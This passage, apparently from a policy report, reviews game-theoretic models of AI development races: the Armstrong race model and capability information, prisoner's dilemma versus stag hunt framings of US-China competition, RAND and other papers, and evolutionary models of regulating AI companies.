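| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

The risk of disaster is lowest in every row when teams know nothing about their capabilities. Each team is then as likely as any other to be the strongest, so it must take seriously the chance that it will win and cause the disaster itself. Once teams know their capabilities, those that are weak or closely matched have a stronger reason to cut corners on safety.

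Whether public information is more dangerous than private information depends on µ and *e*. With private information, the winner is careless only if its own capability is low, and a weak team wins only if every other team is weak too, which becomes unlikely very quickly as µ grows. With public information, the winner is careless whenever a rival is close behind, however capable they both are, and close finishes become rarer much more slowly. For two teams at enmity 1 and µ = 5, the risk is about 5% with private information and 19% with public information. At enmity 0.5, public information is safer until µ reaches about 1.67, which is why it is still slightly safer in the second row of the table.

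### What the model adds to expert opinion

In the no-information case, more teams and more enmity make the race more dangerous, as one would expect. The two enter the formula only as a product, so halving enmity reduces the risk exactly as much as halving the number of teams. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust between groups and encouraging them to merge. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms makes the race faster and riskier.

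With private information, adding teams can lower the risk instead of raising it, because only weak teams take large risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. But this reversal has little practical value. At enmity 0.5, five teams are safer than two only if µ is above about 3.8, where the risk is about 5% with either number. Armstrong and colleagues add that anyone who split up teams for this reason would have to make sure that the resulting teams did not remember each other's capabilities.

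Experts would be least likely to volunteer the information result, which bears on a proposal that many of them support. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 98% of them agreed that leading labs should test their models for dangerous capabilities and let third parties audit them. Such tests also show a lab how strong it is. In the first row of the table, that knowledge doubles the risk from 25% to 50%, and publishing everyone's results raises it slightly more.

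This is a weak argument against testing. In the model, every team already knows exactly how much danger each cut in safety adds, so the model leaves out the main reason to test, which is to find hazards that the lab can then fix. It is a better argument for asking separately who should see the results, since agreeing to test doesn't settle that. Armstrong and colleagues recommend more sharing when enmity is low and capability matters little, and more secrecy when enmity is high or capability matters a lot. They acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, and so to reach agreements that would make the race safer.

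### The information result when luck plays a part

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score wins for certain, even if it is ahead by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a paper in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, relax this assumption for a race between two states. The state with the higher score is only more likely to win, and a parameter *m*, which they call decisiveness, determines how much more likely. State 1's probability of winning depends on its lead *d*, its score minus its rival's:

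P(state 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)).

If *d* is 0.1, the leader wins 52% of the time at *m* = 1, 65% at *m* = 6 and 99% at *m* = 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 one.

Luck affects safety most when states know they are evenly matched. In the 2013 model, such rivals take no precautions because the gap between them is zero. If decisiveness *m* is finite, weighing gain against loss leads each state to choose a safety level of 2/(*me*), capped at 1. When enmity *e* is 0.9, each state chooses full safety if *m* is 2, a safety level of 0.37 if *m* is 6, and 0.11 if *m* is 20. When the outcome depends largely on luck, a small sacrifice of safety hardly improves a state's chances, so neither state has much reason to make one.

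Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. With µ = 1.44 and enmity 0.9, private information becomes safer above *m* = 6. Below that point, public information is safer because states that learn they are far apart compete less hard. Above it, the danger that states learn they are close together outweighs this benefit. Emery-Xu and colleagues also confirm that having no information is never riskier than having private information.

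The case for secrecy is weaker in this example than the switch suggests. In the limit, where the 2013 formulas apply, the risk at these values is about 49.5% whether information is private or public. So the extra danger from public information arises almost only in races that are decisive but still leave some room for luck. A larger µ would widen the difference.

Few experts would have an opinion on whether *m*, a parameter in an exponential function, is above or below 6, but the question can be put in more familiar terms. A team gains a lead of half a point by giving up half of all possible precautions, and at *m* = 6 a team with that lead wins 95% of the time. An engineer could say whether that sounds right for a race to a new AI system. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead infer decisiveness from how certain the participants in a race sounded. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235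 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results on fission. By 1942, American and British officials could forecast fairly well when they would have a bomb, and the United States spent heavily and worried less about safety. However, it had also entered the war in December 1941, which could explain much of the change.

Their other historical cases have a similar weakness. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles but kept the real numbers secret, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, and in 1961 it turned out to have 40 to the Soviet Union's four. Emery-Xu and colleagues see this as the behaviour of a state that thinks it is weak and lacks public information. They contrast it with Sputnik, which the Soviet Union launched openly in 1957. The United States,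 a close rival, had its own satellite in orbit within four months. Both cases fit the model, but they show how fast states built things and provide little evidence of how much safety they gave up. In the missile case, the US Air Force also overestimated Soviet strength, while states in the model are uncertain about a rival's strength but have no false beliefs about it.

Knowing how strong a rival is differs from having access to its discoveries. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that immediately publish all their findings about capability. No lab can then get ahead of the others, and they slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan describes this as an ideal case, because real labs publish late and keep some research private.

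### Other assumptions

A second restriction, which makes the 2013 model too optimistic, is that only the winner can cause a disaster. In real races, a losing team can also do harm through careless tests and failed attempts. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let the overall level of safety depend on both states, with a weight between one half and one for the winner. When the loser's weight is larger, each state bears less of the harm from its own carelessness and takes fewer precautions. With no information, enmity 1 and equal weights, safety is half as high as in the original model. In the first row of the table, it would fall from 0.75 to 0.375, and the risk would rise from 25% to about 62%.

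The model's value of zero for a disaster is mostly a choice of scale, though it can look like a way of playing down extinction. Enmity is the difference between winning and losing, divided by the difference between winning and disaster. If a team values winning at 10, losing at 0 and disaster at −990, its enmity is 10/1,000, or 0.01. With two such teams, µ = 1.5 and public information, the risk is below 1%. With private information it is still about 15%, because the teams' scores are then so close that a tiny cut in safety can decide the race. The high risks in the table therefore depend on teams seeing a rival's victory as nearly as bad as a disaster, or not believing that a disaster would be so bad.

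The model also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for everyone. A team that expected to escape the worst of it would take more risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, as some research on wartime casualties suggests. In their model, a democracy takes less care against an autocratic rival than against another democracy, because it responds to the rival's carelessness.

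Armstrong and colleagues do not consider enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. With public information, raising enmity above 1 does not change the risk, because a runner-up at enmity 1 already gives up all its precautions and can do nothing more to threaten the leader. Without information, the formula µ/(*en*) still holds, so safety continues to fall as enmity rises. At enmity 1.5, the 25% risk in the first row becomes 50%.

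A more important simplification is that each team makes a single decision. Armstrong and colleagues describe a process in which teams gradually reduce their safety in response to each other, but their equations contain only the end point. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, classify the model as a static game for this reason. In their own model, two firms can speed up or pause at any time, and hidden capabilities make a joint slowdown harder to sustain. So the advice to keep capabilities secret is safest for rivals who are certain to race anyway, because secrecy can prevent rivals who might agree to slow down from checking on each other.

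Teams in the 2013 model also calculate their best choices, which people may not do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option earned more and moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers expected people to be more careful when the maximum was higher, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one.

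Participants who had fallen behind also chose the unsafe option more often, and those who were ahead chose it less often. This matches the 2013 model with public information, in which the runner-up takes less care than the leader. But the researchers had not planned that analysis, and in the data from 338 participants the effect of position was barely significant in one version and not significant in another. The setback affected only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment doesn't test how people behave when a disaster would hit everyone. Its clearest lesson for modellers is that people may respond more to a rival's last move than to the size of the danger.

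Finally, the model has no regulator to inspect teams or punish carelessness, so it can represent a policy only as a change in one of its existing quantities. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) model a proposal this way, under which AI developers promise to give a large share of any enormous future profits to good causes. If all the teams sign, the winner keeps less and the losers value part of what it gives away. This narrows the gap between winning and losing, which has the same effect as lowering enmity.

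Let τ be the share of the prize that the winner gives away and *w* the teams' dislike of the causes that receive it, measured on the same scale as enmity. The clause multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τ*w*). If the teams promise half of the prize and *w* is 0.2, enmity falls from 1 to about 0.56. For two teams with public information and µ = 1.5, this lowers the risk of disaster from 52% to 32%.

Bova and colleagues also calculate when firms would want to sign. With two firms, µ = 2 and enmity 0.5, both are better off signing even if they promise to give away the entire prize, as long as *w* is no higher than about 0.4, because they value the added safety more than the profits they give up. The more dangerous the race, the more they gain from signing. The calculation assumes that the winner keeps its promise, but Bova and colleagues note that a company with such profits might have the power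 to disrupt legal enforcement.

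## Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt: the US-China race as a simple game

In the 2013 race model, each team chooses a level of safety anywhere from none to full. Much of the debate about the United States and China uses a simpler model, in which each country either holds back or races. Brundage thought that the 2013 model implicitly treats competition over AI as a prisoner's dilemma, and he asked whether a stag hunt would fit better. Two countries that trust each other enough will hold back in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma they will race even if they trust each other completely.

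### Brundage's question

By 2017, many commentators said the United States and China were in an "AI arms race". Brundage thought the prisoner's dilemma arguably described driverless cars, where competition to be first on the road had already led to several deaths. But he gave four reasons why countries might prefer to cooperate on AI.

AI is software, so many countries can use it and profit from it at once. Countries could also develop it together, in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory. Falling behind may be tolerable if AI helps defenders more than attackers, or if distance protects the weaker side. The race will also last for years, so a country that breaks an agreement can expect the other to respond.

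The last reason, the prospect of a response, is weaker than the rest. It can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma, so it doesn't show that the payoffs are those of a stag hunt. Brundage notes that his version combines all future responses into a single choice.

Brundage predicted only that countries might avoid a dangerous arms race if they can find ways to signal their intentions. He called the analysis partial and said the right game might be neither of the two. The evidence that his question changed anyone's thinking is one comment from a researcher, who hadn't considered asking which game it was and found that doing so prompted "thinking about different questions". Brundage counted this as a clear win, though he later described the evidence as anecdotal. The comment shows that the question interested a colleague, but not that anyone revised a forecast or a policy.

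In the payoff table from the start of the report, a country's best choice depends heavily on *b*, the value of racing alone. In the stag hunt, with a = 4, b = 3, d = 2 and c = 0, a country should hold back if *p*, its confidence that its rival will do the same, is above two-thirds. If *b* is 5 instead, the country should always race.

The change between the two games is gradual. At b = 3.5, a country needs to be 80% confident that its rival will show restraint before doing so itself, and at b = 3.9 it needs to be 95% confident. When racing alone is nearly as good as joint restraint, cooperation is therefore hardly easier to achieve in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma.

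Verbal accounts of the race usually leave out *b*. The statement "Both countries would be better off if both slowed down, but each would be worse off slowing down alone" is true of both sets of numbers, because it means only that *a* is greater than *d* and *d* is greater than *c*. It doesn't specify what a country would do if it were sure that its rival had slowed down.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that arms control would be unstable because of the incentive to race ahead and the fear that others would do so. An August 2026 post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, quotes this as a typical case for racing. That fear alone would be enough to start a race in a stag hunt. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if a country would still have an incentive to race after its rival had stopped.

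### Five factors and four policy steps

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, applied the same kind of table to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Companies cooperate, in their sense, when they maintain an acceptable level of spending on safety, security and social impact. They can still compete on everything else.

They ask why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, don't abandon safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulators, courts and customers make unsafe products expensive for the company that sells them. They expect these pressures to be weaker in AI, where customers can't easily judge a system's safety and much of the harm falls on other people.

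A company should cooperate if cooperating has a higher expected value than defecting, given its beliefs about the other company. Askell and colleagues derive five factors from this rule. The table applies each to the stag hunt above, where the required confidence starts at 67%.

| Factor | Meaning | Change in the example | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | The other side seems likelier to cooperate | *p* rises | 67% |
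| Shared upside | Mutual cooperation is worth more | *a* from 4 to 5 | 50% |
| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs less | *c* from 0 to 1 | 50% |
| Low advantage | Defecting alone gains less | *b* from 3 to 2 | 50% |
| Shared downside | Mutual defection is worse | *d* from 2 to 1 | 50% |

In the prisoner's dilemma with *b* = 5, neither more trust nor a one-point change in *c* or *d* makes a difference, because a country still does better by cheating on a cooperative rival. If *a* rises to 6 or *b* falls to 3, cooperating becomes the better choice for a country that is more than two-thirds confident its rival will cooperate. Askell and colleagues note that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt, but not the reverse. Someone who doesn't know which game is being played should therefore try to raise the gains from joint restraint and reduce the gains from cheating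 before working on trust.

The four policy steps are to promote accurate beliefs about the chances of cooperation, collaborate on shared research problems, open more of AI development to oversight, and reward high safety standards. Companies could, for example, build safety datasets together, let outside visitors into their laboratories or pay people who find flaws in their systems. Those that behave well could get early access to the newest computing hardware. Askell and colleagues expect good incentives to help with all five factors, and they expect openness to work best when both sides increase it gradually, so that neither risks much at any point.

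The step on openness partly conflicts with the 2013 race model, in which teams that learn they are evenly matched become less careful. The conflict is smaller if companies reveal their safety practices but not how capable their systems are.

The steps are also harder to apply to countries than to companies. Askell and colleagues point to the US nuclear industry's own inspection body, which may work well because a government regulator can back it with penalties. No regulator has that power over the United States and China.

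The researchers acknowledge other limits. Companies can cooperate to different degrees, may neglect safety without meaning to, and can't always tell whether a competitor is keeping an agreement. The analysis also assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first, although some business research finds that later entrants often do better.

### The RAND model of two countries

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) derive the payoffs from more basic quantities. In their model, two countries choose simultaneously between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks.

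The country that develops AGI first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability *x*, which is below 50%. If at least one accelerates, both suffer a shared harm *k*, which covers misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

Suppose the rival keeps to the baseline. By accelerating, a country raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, which is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) on average, but it also brings on the cost *k*. It therefore gains by accelerating if

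(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *k*.

If the rival is already accelerating, both countries will bear the cost *k* anyway, so accelerating brings the same gain at no extra cost and is always the best reply. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the gain from accelerating is greater than *k*. When the gain is smaller, the game is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, with the same structure as a stag hunt.

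With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25, the gain from racing is 0.25 × 80 = 20. The table shows one country's average payoff for two values of *k*.

| Shared cost | Both baseline | Accelerate alone | Both accelerate | Baseline alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 10 | 60 | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| k = 30 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 10 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma and the second is a stag hunt. In the second, a country needs to be two-thirds confident that its rival won't race, because the gain from racing divided by the shared cost is 20/30. The same formula applies whenever the shared cost *k* exceeds the gain. If *k* is only slightly larger, each country needs to be almost certain of the other, so an agreement is possible but very fragile.

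The result depends on the assumption that a second country adds no danger by accelerating. If each country that accelerates instead adds 15 to the cost, the total is still 30 when both do. But a country that accelerates alone adds only 15, less than its gain of 20, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. If the first country adds 15 and the second adds 25, a country does worse by accelerating when the other does. The game is then chicken, in which each side wants to do the opposite of the other. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic under their own assumptions, but they list a cost that depends on both countries' choices as a topic for future work.

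They also assume that both countries see the risks and benefits the same way. If Washington puts *k* at 30 and Beijing puts it at 10, Beijing will accelerate regardless of what Washington does. Washington will accelerate too if it knows this, so a race can start even if only one government doubts the danger.

Despite the report's title, its equations don't determine which game the United States and China are playing, because the researchers do not estimate *A*, *B*, *x* or *k*. Their claim that incentives will keep favouring acceleration until the countries have ways to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the risks is a judgement about what governments currently believe.

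In the second version of the model, the countries choose a pace in every round. With probability *r*, AGI does not arrive in a given round. Until it arrives, they earn ordinary returns from gradual progress in AI. One possible strategy is for both to keep to the baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently.

This example uses the prisoner's dilemma with k = 10. It assumes that ordinary returns are the same whether both countries hold back or both race, and that a country accelerating alone earns an extra 5 in that round. If *r* is 0.9, the head start matters only in the 10% of cases in which AGI arrives immediately, so it is worth 2 on average. The extra return is worth 4.5. Cheating therefore gains a country 6.5 but leaves it worse off overall, because both countries then race until AGI arrives, which brings a shared loss of 10.

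If *r* is 0.5, the head start is worth 10 and the extra return is worth 2.5, so a country does better by cheating. With these numbers, the agreement holds only while the chance that AGI arrives in a given round is below one in three.

A round here is the time it takes a country to notice that its rival has cheated and respond, so faster detection makes cheating less attractive. The probability that AGI will arrive within a round is a matter of expert judgement, and forecasts of such events can shift by decades depending on how the question is worded. Abraham and colleagues hold the probability constant but suggest that it may rise as research accumulates. If it does, an agreement that works early on could fail as AGI gets close, and countries that expected this might start racing sooner.

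### Root's sequence of games

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts with a simple game and adds assumptions one at a time. In the first version, the United States and China play a prisoner's dilemma once. Economic growth is highest if both cooperate, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other.

This differs from deterrence through sabotage. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* predicts that countries may give up bids for AI supremacy because they expect rivals to attack their data centres. The threat works only if a country that holds back is left alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country gains from sabotage whatever the other does, so both suffer it and neither has a reason to hold back. Mazarr's RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance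 and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

Root then adds "wonder weapons", destabilising weapons that an AGI breakthrough might produce. They strengthen the incentive to compete. In the earlier example, they might raise the value of racing alone from 5 to 7 and lower the value of holding back alone from 0 to −2.

Repeated play also makes matters worse in Root's analysis, but it can sustain cooperation in the model of Abraham and colleagues. The two results are compatible because repetition helps when a victim can punish a cheat later, but can do harm when an early advantage grows each round and leaves the victim too weak to respond. The possibility of a pre-emptive strike adds to the instability, since a country that waits may be attacked first.

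Only Root's last addition could favor cooperation, in this case on non-proliferation. It consists of cumulative risks, such as misuse, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) and the spread of dangerous systems.

In the example, a = 4, b = 5, d = 2 and c = 0, and such risks subtract a shared loss from every outcome in which somebody races. Any loss above 1 makes racing alone worth less than 4 and turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. With wonder weapons, the loss has to be above 3, and at a loss of 4 each country still needs to be 80% confident that the other will hold back. Whether the last step can undo the earlier ones therefore depends on how large the shared danger is compared with the military prize.

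### The case against the prisoner's dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions behind the case for racing make racing unwise. The usual case is that artificial superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks) would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this, along with the assumption that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival.

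They point to three dangers. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project is finished. A system powerful enough to defeat a great power would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. The few people in charge of such a system would have a decisive advantage over their own country's institutions, which would undermine the democracy the race was meant to protect.

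Each danger lowers the value of racing while the other country holds back. Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the race as a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. They treat a possible attack as a cost to the country that races, while in Root's games the option to strike first intensifies competition. Which effect is stronger depends on whether a limited strike would succeed and stay limited, a question for military specialists.

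Katzke and Futerman's illustrative table gives a country a payoff of 10 if both countries hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. (The table lists the two countries' payoffs in the reverse of the usual order.) With these numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still be sufficient.

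The required confidence also depends on the value of racing alone, so their explanation that it falls as joint restraint becomes more valuable compared with an open race isn't quite right. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the gap between joint restraint and an open race would be the same, but the required confidence would be 50%.

Another of their examples is much less encouraging. The United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the US government considers Chinese dominance at least as bad as losing control, it will build. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too.

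Arms control agreements are rare, and one explanation from arms control research is that inspections good enough to prove compliance often reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman, who discuss this problem, think superintelligence would be an easier case than AI in general, because a huge training project looks different from ordinary civilian use and countries could keep it apart from military computers. They acknowledge that this would change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or train with much less computing power.

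*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* gives a more explicit calculation. Its author, who teaches philosophy, assumes that nothing happens if neither side builds superintelligence, that a side that builds alone wins, and that each has an even chance if both build. The winner loses control of the system with probability *q*, which is a disaster for everyone. Let *W* be the value of winning and *D* the size of the loss in a disaster. Building alone is worse than a joint pause when *qD* is greater than (1 − *q*)*W*, or

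*q* > *W*/(*W* + *D*).

If a disaster is as bad as winning is good, the risk of disaster must be above 50% for the game to be a stag hunt. The threshold falls to 10% if a disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post replies to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence fails with AGI unless the risk is well above 50%, because building the system and using it are the same act.

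Despite their opposite titles, this model and the RAND report's single-round game have the same structure. Each compares what a country expects to gain by racing with a danger that everyone shares. They differ in the assumed sizes of that gain and danger, which neither model can determine.

At the dividing line between the two games, an agreement works only if each side is certain that the other will comply. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, each side must be 90% confident of this when *q* is 11%, but only 44% confident when *q* is 20%. The post assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good. It notes that making losing worse never turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but doing so does make cooperation harder. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the required confidence at a risk of 20% rises from 44% to 62%. Ash's worry about being at the mercy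 of a rival is therefore an argument for strong verification even if the race is a stag hunt.

One reader objected that the benefit of winning might be as large as the harm from a disaster, if the winner gained control over the long-term future. The reader then dropped the objection because real decision-makers don't reason that way, but thought that leaders might hope for radical life extension. The author accepted that this hope could influence the heads of AI companies, though probably not most governments.

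Alternatively, losing might not be so bad, perhaps because the rival would use its power tolerably well. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing −6 and a disaster −90. When the risk of disaster is below about 2%, both countries would prefer an open race to a joint pause, so neither would want an agreement to pause. Game theorists call this deadlock. Between 2% and 10% the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above 10% it is a stag hunt.

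Some experts see benefits in moving faster. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from the University of Pennsylvania and RAND, includes one by Sarah Kreps on how accelerating AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable. If that effect were large enough, the game would be a deadlock.

To show that leaders take the danger seriously, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites two heads of AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, who have put the risk at 10% or more. The evidence about governments is thinner. The author mentions a speech in which Xi Jinping referred to loss of control, but finds it hard to interpret.

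### Talk of a race

Some researchers object to describing AI development as a race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warn that this description could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and increase the risk of conflict. They look for alternatives that would encourage collaboration. A commentary from CNAS (2019), an American security think tank, goes further, arguing that the real danger for each country is that the perception of a race will push everyone to deploy unsafe systems, rather than that the country will fall behind.

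In a stag hunt where each government holds back only if it is more than two-thirds confident that the other will too, a speech that lowers one government's confidence from 70% to 60% is enough to start a race. In a prisoner's dilemma, both governments would race anyway, so the same speech has no effect unless it changes what they think they have to gain. Calling the situation a prisoner's dilemma could therefore do harm if it is actually a stag hunt.

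One reply is that people talk about a race partly because there is one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledge that the rhetoric reflects real changes, including companies' competition for scarce researchers and China's announced ambition to lead in AI. Gentler language wouldn't reassure a government that could see its rival building data centres. Askell and colleagues also warn that hostile rhetoric can be self-fulfilling, but the remedy they propose is accurate information about shared interests.

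The games had reached the newspapers by September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive was urging rivals to slow down together. Kluth's Bloomberg Opinion column *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* uses three of them. It first compares the United States and China to the two prisoners, who would do better to cooperate if they could trust each other. But trust is the obstacle in a stag hunt, whereas in a single prisoner's dilemma, a prisoner who is certain the other will stay silent still gains by confessing.

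Kluth then suggests that chicken may be a better comparison, because the rivals could blunder into a disaster that neither wants. In chicken, however, a driver who is sure that the other won't swerve will swerve. In Kluth's own account, Donald Trump says that "whoever wins AI wins", and Beijing sees no way to ease off without losing. Governments with these views would keep racing if the other side raced, as in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

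Kluth proposes that the two countries start playing a stag hunt, with AI's benefits to humanity as the stag. For that to happen, each would have to expect less from racing alone, either because the payoff had changed or because it was always smaller than they had thought. Kluth also doubts that Cold War games will still fit if AI models become players, since such systems might not share the human instinct to avoid catastrophe.

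## Models of regulation and competition among AI companies

The 2013 race model left out governments that can inspect and punish AI companies. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) adds a simple regulator to an evolutionary game. In this game, regulation is useful in some races, unnecessary in others, and in the rest holds back innovation that would have left the companies better off.

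### The evolutionary race

Two companies race through *W* development steps towards a prize *B*, which represents supremacy in some field of AI. At each step, a company plays either SAFE, which costs *c* and moves it forward at speed 1, or UNSAFE, which costs nothing and moves it forward at speed *s*. A company that always plays UNSAFE therefore needs only *W*/*s* steps. The companies also share a market worth *b* at each step, in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish takes the prize, and companies that finish together split it.

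A company that plays UNSAFE throughout suffers a disaster with probability *r* and loses everything it has earned. If it plays UNSAFE half the time, the probability is half as large. The model's only form of regulation is a probability *f*, at each UNSAFE step, that somebody discovers what the company is doing, in which case it earns nothing from the market in that step.

In a population of 100 companies that race in pairs, some always play SAFE, some always play UNSAFE, and others start with SAFE and then repeat their rival's previous move. Occasionally, a company compares its average earnings per step with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β*g*)), where *g* is how much more the other earns per step. At β = 0.1, a company copies one that earns 10 more per step about 73% of the time. Rare random changes reintroduce strategies that have died out.

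Han and colleagues use *c* = 1, *b* = 4, *s* = 1.5, *B* = 10,000 and, for a short race, *W* = 100. They set the chance of discovery at 0.5 and, in one case, the disaster risk at 0.6. Two SAFE companies then each earn 50 per step from their 5,000 share of the prize, plus a net 1 from the market. An UNSAFE company that meets a SAFE one wins the whole prize in 67 steps. It would earn about 151 per step, but the disaster risk cuts this to about 60. The table gives a company's average earnings per step.

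| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **Company plays SAFE** | 51 | 1.8 |
| **Company plays UNSAFE** | 60.5 | 30.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. UNSAFE spreads through the population, although everybody would earn more if all played SAFE.

At a disaster risk of 0.9, the bottom row falls to 15.1 and 7.7, and the game becomes a stag hunt. SAFE spreads more easily because it earns more on average against a rival who is equally likely to play either strategy. At a risk of 0.2, the bottom row rises to 121 and 61.2. UNSAFE takes over again, but now the companies earn more than they would if all played SAFE.

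In a short race the prize dwarfs the market, so one can ignore market income and find the dividing lines from the prize alone. Everybody earns more under SAFE if

*r* > 1 − 1/*s*,

and SAFE is the strategy that spreads if

*r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

With *s* = 1.5, the boundaries between the zones are at 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where unsafe companies take over, which leaves everyone worse off, and regulation is useful. Above 0.78, in the compliance zone, companies choose SAFE without a regulator. Below 0.33, in the innovation zone, forcing companies to play SAFE would lower their earnings.

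The chance of discovery has little effect in the short race. Raising this chance, *f*, from 0 to 1 lowers the upper line only from about 0.775 to 0.76, because a discovered company loses a few points of market income while the prize is worth 150 per step. Han and colleagues also tested a version in which a discovered company loses its market income in all later steps, and the short race did not change. To deter corner-cutting here, a regulator would need a penalty that reduced the prize.

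Han and colleagues conclude that controlling speed is essential in short races, but partial control would achieve little in their model. Cutting *s* from 1.5 to 1.1 lowers the upper line only from 0.78 to 0.70, because even a tiny lead wins the whole prize.

In a very long race, with *W* at a million, the prize is worth a hundredth of a point per step and companies depend on market income. If the chance that UNSAFE play is discovered is 0.5 and the disaster risk is 0.2, two SAFE companies earn about 1.0 per step each and two UNSAFE ones about 1.2. SAFE still spreads, because a company that plays UNSAFE against a SAFE rival loses its income to that rival half the time. Han and colleagues infer that a regulator should encourage risk-taking in this case, for example by monitoring less.

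### How much the case against regulation depends on

The innovation zone depends on counting earnings per step. Over an entire short race, two SAFE companies earn 5,100 each, and so do two UNSAFE ones if nothing goes wrong, so any risk of disaster leaves the UNSAFE companies worse off. UNSAFE does better at low risk only because the prize arrives a third sooner, which the model treats as making it worth 50% more. That is reasonable for companies that go straight on to the next product, but much less so for a race that happens once, such as a race to AGI.

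Who suffers the disaster also matters. Han and colleagues found that their short-race results hold when competitors share the loss, but they measure social welfare by the developers' average earnings, which leaves out harm to outsiders. If a disaster costs outsiders nine times what it costs the company, UNSAFE is better for society only when the risk is below about 3%, rather than 33%. The advice to leave low-risk races alone therefore suits products whose failures mainly hurt the maker, and is of little use for the dangers that most worry AI safety researchers.

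*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) reviews later versions of the model that include explicit sanctions. Punishing every unsafe company reduces unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone, but it also does damage by suppressing that behaviour in the innovation zone. Punishing only companies that voluntarily committed to safety and then broke that commitment avoids most of this over-regulation.

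### Unequal companies

In the original model, any company may race any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models up to about a thousand companies on networks, where each company competes with and copies only its neighbours. The results barely changed on a square grid, where each company has four neighbours. On networks where a few companies (hubs) have very many links and most have few, unsafe play became much rarer in the dilemma zone, though it did not vanish.

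The difference comes from hubs, the companies with many rivals. A hub's neighbours soon copy it, which lowers a careless hub's earnings but lets a careful hub keep earning. The result also depends on hubs earning more simply because they take part in more races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each company's earnings by its number of rivals, the benefit largely disappeared.

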